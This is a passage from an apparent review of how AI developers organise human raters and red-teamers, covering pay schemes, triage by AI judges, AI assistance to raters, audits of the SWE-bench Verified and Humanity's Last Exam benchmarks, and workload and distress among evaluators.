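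The researchers read some of the arbitrators' explanations and found them thoughtful, but did not test whether the arbitrators' ratings were more accurate. Agreement across all annotators (alpha) was 0.50, similar to that in earlier red-teaming projects. Some disputes were about what the rules meant, such as whether a fictional story could break them, and a calibration round might have settled those with less work.

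Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with datasets from other projects, which had used different models and different people. To find out how much the instructions help, a developer could give half of a new group of red-teamers the STAR template and the other half an open brief, and count the distinct faults each half finds on the same model. It could test training the same way. Han and E, in *Statement of Interest*, argue that red-teamers get little help to learn and calibrate their judgement over time, but offer no test of what would help.

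### Payment by result

The evidence on paying by result covers evaluators more than red-teamers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites a 2011 study in which bonuses for correct answers to gold items made workers more accurate. It also cites a payment scheme that encourages people to skip questions when they are unsure.

A bonus can also work as a continuing selection test. If raters earn $5 for getting at least 18 of 20 gold items right, those who are 95 percent accurate will earn an average of $4.62 and those who are 80 percent accurate will earn $1.03, so more of the good raters should stay. But the bonus also makes it more profitable to recognise the gold items, and raters who can spot them by comparing file sizes would collect it every time. Developers should fix any leaks that reveal the gold items before offering a bonus.

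No study has yet directly compared paying red-teamers for time with paying them for success. STAR paid for time and Guo and colleagues' bounty paid for success, but they used different tasks and models. An organiser could test the two approaches by randomly assigning red-teamers to an hourly wage or to a lower wage plus a bounty, with the same expected cost, and counting the distinct faults each group finds.

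### Triage by automated judges

Developers can use AI judges to decide which outputs or reports people need to see. One method is to send people the cases on which two judges disagree, because disagreement is a good sign that a case is hard. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested AI judges on answers to riddles from many cultures. Human raters disagreed about whether an answer was right in 27 percent of cases where the judges disagreed, but in only about 3 percent of cases where the judges agreed.

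Agreement between judges is a weaker sign that a case is easy, because the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9 percent of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. Each also rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. In red-teaming, judges might likewise reject valid reports of new kinds of attack.

Combining different types of judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" and found that the two tended to be wrong about the same cases. Passing uncertain cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

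A developer therefore needs people to check some of the cases on which the judges agree. Suppose two judges agree on 900 of 1,000 reports, and both are wrong on 45 of those 900. If people read only the 100 disputed reports, they will miss all 45 errors. If they also read 100 of the others, chosen at random, they should find about five. The other 40 will remain uncorrected, but the developer can estimate that the judges are wrong in roughly one in 20 of the cases they agree on.

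Another method is to send people the cases where a single AI judge is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind, in which an AI judge and human raters assessed whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. The judge was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and a majority vote of the raters was right on 80.6 percent. On the 280 sentences where the judge was least confident, however, the raters were right 71.3 percent of the time and the judge 60.5 percent. Using the raters for those sentences and the judge for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 percent.

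*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) later found almost no benefit on a wider set of tasks, including difficult science questions and detecting deception by AI. The AI alone was right 68.9 percent of the time, and sending some cases to people raised this to 69.3 percent. People were right and the AI wrong in 8.9 percent of cases, so sending exactly those cases to people could have raised accuracy to nearly 78 percent. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and its confidence did not help identify those cases.

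The choice of threshold may explain a little of the difference. Jain and colleagues picked one that did well on the same sentences they used to report the result, which tends to inflate it, while Xu and colleagues picked theirs on a separate part of the data. But the main difference is how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, which a developer can check on a few hundred cases before deciding how much work to give the AI. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites software engineering research in which triage by confidence let AI replace between 9 and 33 percent of annotators' work without a significant change in agreement.

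### AI assistance to raters

AI can also help people with the cases they do judge. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different kinds of help with sentences that were hard for the AI. The average rater judged 69.3 percent of these sentences correctly without help, and 73.3 percent with the AI's search results and selected quotations. No other kind of help clearly improved accuracy, including those that added the AI's reasoning and verdict.

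Dividing the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why. When it was right, raters who saw the quotations were correct 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were correct 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. They relied on the AI too much, and their losses when it was wrong cancelled out their gains when it was right.

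Combining the quotations with triage and a majority vote raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3 percent, the best result in the study. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict with the AI's confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, although some of the weaker raters may have stopped taking part. Either way, a developer that tests an assistant on newcomers shouldn't assume it will still help them six months later.

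Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the cases where the AI was least confident, human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, but the AI alone scored 37.7 percent. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so they had mostly learned to accept its correct answers and were not much better at catching its mistakes. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with long texts and factual research but not with detecting deception, where developers most need human judges who can overrule an AI.

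The benefits of AI assistance can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. The AI alone did better than unassisted people on every requirement, and people using it did better than the AI alone on most of them. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most. Errors may be easier to spot when checking a document against a list of legal requirements than when judging whether an AI is being deceptive.

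AI assistance is riskier when there is no single right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in conversations about community life, such as reasons for hesitating over vaccines. In the main experiment, people who saw labels suggested by an AI took between 66 and 79 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 seconds for people without suggestions. Part of the extra time went on answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, but there was no sign of the expected time saving. People with suggestions felt more confident and often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels.

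The researchers then graded the AI against those labels, which it had influenced, so its measured performance rose significantly even though it had not improved. A developer that gives evaluators AI suggestions could make the same mistake when it tests its next model, especially if that model resembles the one that made the suggestions. It can avoid this by having some raters score a random sample of outputs without help and using only those scores to judge the AI.

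## Audits and workers' accounts of large evaluation workforces

Most tests of quality checks involve a few dozen people for a few weeks. Large evaluation projects also have deadlines, turnover and clients who change their minds, and the evidence about these projects comes mainly from audits and interviews with workers. An audit counts the errors in a finished product but rarely shows what caused them. Workers can describe causes, such as a rule that nobody explained, but a handful of interviews can't show how common those causes are.

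### Ninety-three developers screen a coding test

SWE-bench is a collection of real software problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. Those tests come from the programmers who originally fixed the bug, so they sometimes reject good solutions that differ from the original. In one case, a user had complained that a setting had no effect. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw.

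OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company had 93 developers who knew Python weed out such problems. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 problems themselves and used them as an entry test, giving each candidate detailed feedback. The developers then screened 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three of them judged each problem, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions.

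OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any problem rated 2 or 3, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a problem. This rule combines evaluators' judgements the way a red team combines its findings. If each reviewer independently spots 60 percent of real faults, the three together will spot 94 percent, while a majority vote would catch only 65 percent. The rule also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound problems, the rule discards 27 percent of them, compared with 3 percent under a majority vote.

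The screening removed 68.3 percent of the problems, which OpenAI acknowledged was probably too many. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained for the new test, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 33.2 percent on it, up from 16 percent on the original. Part of the rise may have come from a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests the developers had removed many impossible ones.

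### What the screening missed

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 percent and was rising slowly. To find out whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

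The rate across all 500 problems is almost certainly lower than 59.4 percent. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so a sample of problems that a model often fails will contain an unusually large share of faulty tests. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the 500. The true rate is higher if any of the other 362 are also faulty, but it would reach 59.4 percent only if the same share of them were faulty.

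The sample was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because it was drawn from problems o3 failed, and models tend to pass tests that accept incomplete fixes.

In 49 of the 82 faulty problems, the tests enforced details that the description did not require. One set of tests looked for a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a model that used another name would fail. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for extra features. For one of these, the programmers had fixed three bugs at once and tested all three fixes, but the description mentions only one. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

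Under OpenAI's rule, all three reviewers must have let each of these problems through in 2024. They may have overlooked the mismatch, or noticed it and rated it a 1 (minor). OpenAI released the individual ratings, so researchers could check which happened. The 2026 engineers had an easier search because o3's failures had already shown which problems were most likely to be faulty.

The screening may still have worked well. It removed about 1,160 problems and missed at least 82 faulty ones. If every removal was justified, it caught at most 93 percent of the faulty problems. Three independent reviewers would achieve about the same rate if each spotted 60 percent, so a team can do well overall even when each reviewer misses many faults. Extra reviewers will help less if some faults are hard for everyone to see.

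The test's other weakness was that its problems and solutions are public, and the models had seen some of them in training. More careful screening by people could not have fixed this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used information from the software's release notes that it had learned in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

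OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent of the public set. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. The engineers were also more likely to notice lenient tests, which they considered the main fault in 9.4 percent of the public set, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents.

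Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed faults. But the engineers saw only suspect tasks and could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view, which may have made them more inclined to judge a task faulty. OpenAI could have measured this bias by mixing in tasks that it knew to be sound.

### An open call for hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, from chemistry to Biblical Hebrew. Nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries wrote them, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

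Contributors first had to show that leading AI models couldn't answer their questions. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of the questions, which then went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The organisers expected these reviewers to check that each question met the guidelines, but not to verify every solution in full.

This filter also lets through questions whose official answers are wrong, because the models' answers don't match them. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the models can answer 85 percent of the sound ones. About 143 sound questions will get through, along with all 50 wrong ones. The overall pass rate is then 19 percent, as it was for HLE, but the share of questions with wrong answers has risen from 5 to 26 percent. The 5 percent is an assumption, but any such filter will concentrate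 errors, so later reviewers need to check that the official answers are correct.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its own agents and independent experts, and found that published research contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

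One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an element scientists have made only a few atoms of. FutureHouse objected that oganesson may be neither a gas nor noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it.

### How many answers are wrong

The organisers disputed FutureHouse's figure. They had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. When they counted every question to which even one expert objected, the figure rose to 25 percent. They said this approach was close to FutureHouse's method and gave a similar result.

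| Check | Questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 30% contradicted by published research |
| Organisers, one objection enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% disputed |
| Organisers, several reviewers | Same set | About 18% disputed |
| Organisers, all subjects | Sample of 200 | 15.4% disputed |
| Alibaba | All 2,500 | 27% sound as released, 46% repaired, 28% uncertain |

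Much of the dispute is therefore about how to count objections. OpenAI removed a coding problem if even one reviewer objected, because it cared more about a clean test than about losing good problems. That is sensible for building a test but poor for estimating an error rate, because it counts every reviewer's mistake as a fault in the problem. The organisers say that in several cases one reviewer found a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that others had missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a search of published papers can't confirm.

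The organisers' own method may err in the other direction. For the 15.4 percent estimate, students from leading American universities solved the questions, and the organisers then discussed apparent errors with the students and the question writers until they reached a consensus. The question writers had prizes and their reputations at stake and knew more about their questions than the students did, so some students may have given way when they were right. With a sample of 200, chance alone could move the result by about five percentage points either way.

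The last row of the table comes from *HLE-Verified* (2026), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside experts checked every question and answer, AI models tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's reviewers made the final decision. Where a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the reviewers chose one or combined them.

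The share of incorrect answers in HLE may be lower than 73 percent, because some repairs may have been minor and a question counted as uncertain if the reviewers couldn't settle whether it was valid. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 points higher overall on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original question or answer was wrong. If scores on the rest stayed the same, these gains suggest that such questions made up between 18 and 33 percent of the test. However, AI models had proposed some of the repairs, which may have moved the new answers closer to the answers models tend to produce.

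A dozen professors could have made the same mistakes as HLE's contributors under the same filter and light review, so HLE does not show that a large pool necessarily makes more errors than a small one. The number of contributors did make checking harder, because the questions covered so many specialties that few reviewers could judge more than a small part of them. The organisers' first audit also identified contributors with low acceptance rates as a source of imprecise questions, so records of contributors' earlier work can help direct the checks.

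### Chatbots and borrowed accounts

Audits count errors but don't show whether the assigned person did the task. A rater who is short of time can paste an output into a chatbot and submit its verdict, and the damage can be almost invisible in the overall results.

If raters are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of five will be right 94 percent of the time. If 40 percent of the raters instead secretly copy the same chatbot, which is right 90 percent of the time, the majority will still be right 93 percent of the time overall. But its accuracy will fall from 94 to 46 percent on the outputs that the chatbot misjudges, which are the cases where the developer most needs people.

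If some raters copied a chatbot's answers, they would always agree with each other, so agreement between raters would rise and measuring it would not catch the copying. Ordinary gold items would not catch it either if a chatbot can answer them. The developer would need some gold items that current chatbots get wrong, and would have to replace them as the chatbots improved.

Software that looks for signs of copying will also flag some honest raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters copy, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Of the 135 raters it flags, 45 will be honest. If the developer repeats the check every week and the false alarms are independent, about 40 percent of honest raters will have been flagged at least once after ten weeks. A developer that dismissed people after one alarm would therefore lose many good raters. It would do better to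 talk to flagged raters and watch them do a few tasks.

Borrowed accounts are a related problem, because a skilled person can pass the entry test and then let somebody else do the work. Naderi and Cutler found that 68 percent of supposedly American MTurk workers had used a remote-desktop connection, so an account's stated location is weak evidence of where the worker is. The figure isn't an estimate of fraud, since people also use such connections for innocent reasons, such as reaching their own office computer.

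To catch borrowed accounts, brokers can compare a worker's face with the recorded interview or take screenshots of their computer. This creates sensitive records of every worker to catch a few, and the data exposed in the Mercor breach included such screenshots, according to Bianet. Brokers could instead repeat a short part of the entry test on a video call with a random sample of workers, which would be less intrusive. This would catch borrowed accounts only in the sample, but it would let brokers estimate how common they are.

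### More people and less time

Victoria, as Bianet calls the communications expert who described her isolating introduction to a broker's project, also came under growing time pressure. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who ran over did not get paid for it. The workforce tripled at about the same time. Raters kept refreshing their screens for new tasks, which disappeared within seconds. Victoria's paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours in her last two weeks, and she left after little more than two months.

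If the ratings got worse on this project, the larger pool would be only one possible reason. A shorter time limit encourages raters to skim in a pool of any size. The changing rubrics and unanswered questions would also have confused a team of ten, although team leaders might have found it easier to answer ten people's questions.

When the amount of work stays the same, people in a larger pool each get less practice. Suppose a project has 2,000 hours of rating a week, a newcomer needs 20 hours to learn the rubric, and the client changes the rubric every four weeks. With 100 raters, everyone finishes learning after one week, so a quarter of the ratings come from people who are still learning. With 300 raters, learning takes three weeks and the share rises to three-quarters. The average rating is therefore worse in the larger pool, even though the raters are just as able and have as much time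 for each task.

Practice may also explain why Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters improved between rounds. A project that replaces raters every two months loses such gains each time. The developer could reduce this loss by guaranteeing each rater a minimum number of hours and recruiting only when there is enough work for everyone.

Another of Bianet's witnesses, Deniz, had a steadier job. He spent two years in a team of 30 at the technology company Yandex, which pays its experts less than the big brokers but has a reputation for stability and good team leaders. Then everyone received an email saying the project was over. His account suggests that a small team with regular work can keep its raters for years, but the two projects differed in too many ways to attribute this to team size. An organiser could distinguish the causes by randomly giving some raters more time per task and, separately,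 varying how many people share a fixed amount of work.

Bianet also cites research led from Utrecht University that links unpredictable work to distress and burnout among low-paid crowd workers. The research is broader evidence than two interviews, but it covers a different group of workers. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, invasive screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material. The settlement shows that the complaints were serious enough for the company to pay, but not how many of its workers had the same experience or whether the quality of their ratings suffered. Surge AI faces a lawsuit alleging wage theft.

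### Medical questions for people without medical training

SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises the Guardian's interviews with AI raters, who said they had to assess answers on medical matters they weren't qualified to judge. The raters also complained about unchecked biases and deadlines too short for careful work, and one described "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". Many of the raters now warn their friends and families against using AI.

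SlashGear's writer had done similar work for several outside contractors, without ever learning whose model the work was for, and had also found the time limits too short. This makes the complaint more credible but doesn't show how many raters share it, since people with grievances may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The writer shared many of the raters' concerns but still liked the technology, and noted that human raters are only one part of how companies test and improve a model.

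A larger pool is more likely to include a doctor, but this should reduce mismatched assignments only if the doctor gets the medical tasks. Suppose 5 percent of raters have medical training and tasks go to whoever clicks first. About 5 percent of the medical tasks will then go to someone with training, whether the pool has 100 people or 10,000. If the developer reserved those tasks for trained raters, the 500 in the larger pool could handle far more of them than the five in the smaller one.

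A time limit makes mismatches between raters' knowledge and their tasks worse. A rater who knows little about liver tests might still look up the normal range and notice an error, but not if the limit is two minutes and extra time is unpaid. Letting raters decline tasks without losing money would also help. Otherwise, a rater who admits to knowing nothing about medicine earns less than one who guesses.

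### Strain on red-teamers

Red-teamers have a further difficulty, because succeeding at the job means producing the material that upsets them. The South Korean study of stereotypes about provincial universities, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured this strain in 20 people who attacked AI systems for 45 minutes. They rated their workload on scales from 1 to 10:

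| Aspect of the work | Average score |
|---|---|
| Effort | 8.40 |
| Mental demand | 7.00 |
| Performance | 6.50 |
| Frustration | 5.75 |
| Time pressure | 5.45 |
| Physical demand | 4.05 |

Participants' distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect. They also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their group. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly, and many felt they had gained some power by helping to protect others. Fourteen of the 20 would have liked more time.

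Five participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt hurt or ashamed. The researchers had taken more care than a busy contractor is likely to. They had excluded seven applicants with signs of possible trauma, watched participants for distress, and provided a meditation break, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling. No participant reported lasting distress.

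These reactions can't be blamed on an overcrowded project or a lack of instructions. Participants had a 20-minute introduction, example prompts and full pay even if they stopped early. However, the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of insults about participants' own universities from that of any tiring 45-minute task. Participants also completed the final questionnaires immediately after the session, when distress was probably near its peak.

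If the same share of a 1,000-person red team needed follow-up support, 250 people would need it. Because the study had only 20 participants, the true figure could be from about 90 to 490. A developer that expands its red team therefore has to expand its support staff too. The experience of participants during 45 minutes in a carefully run study is also little evidence of what happens after six months of daily work.

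A larger pool can also protect people, if the developer uses it to reduce the time each person spends on disturbing work. If 100 hours of such work are split evenly, 20 red-teamers each do five hours, while 100 red-teamers each do one. Nobody yet knows whether five people doing one hour each suffer less in total than one person doing five, but the developer could at least let people move to other work before they reach their limit. On a project that pays only for completed attacks, people may stay too long because they can't afford to stop.
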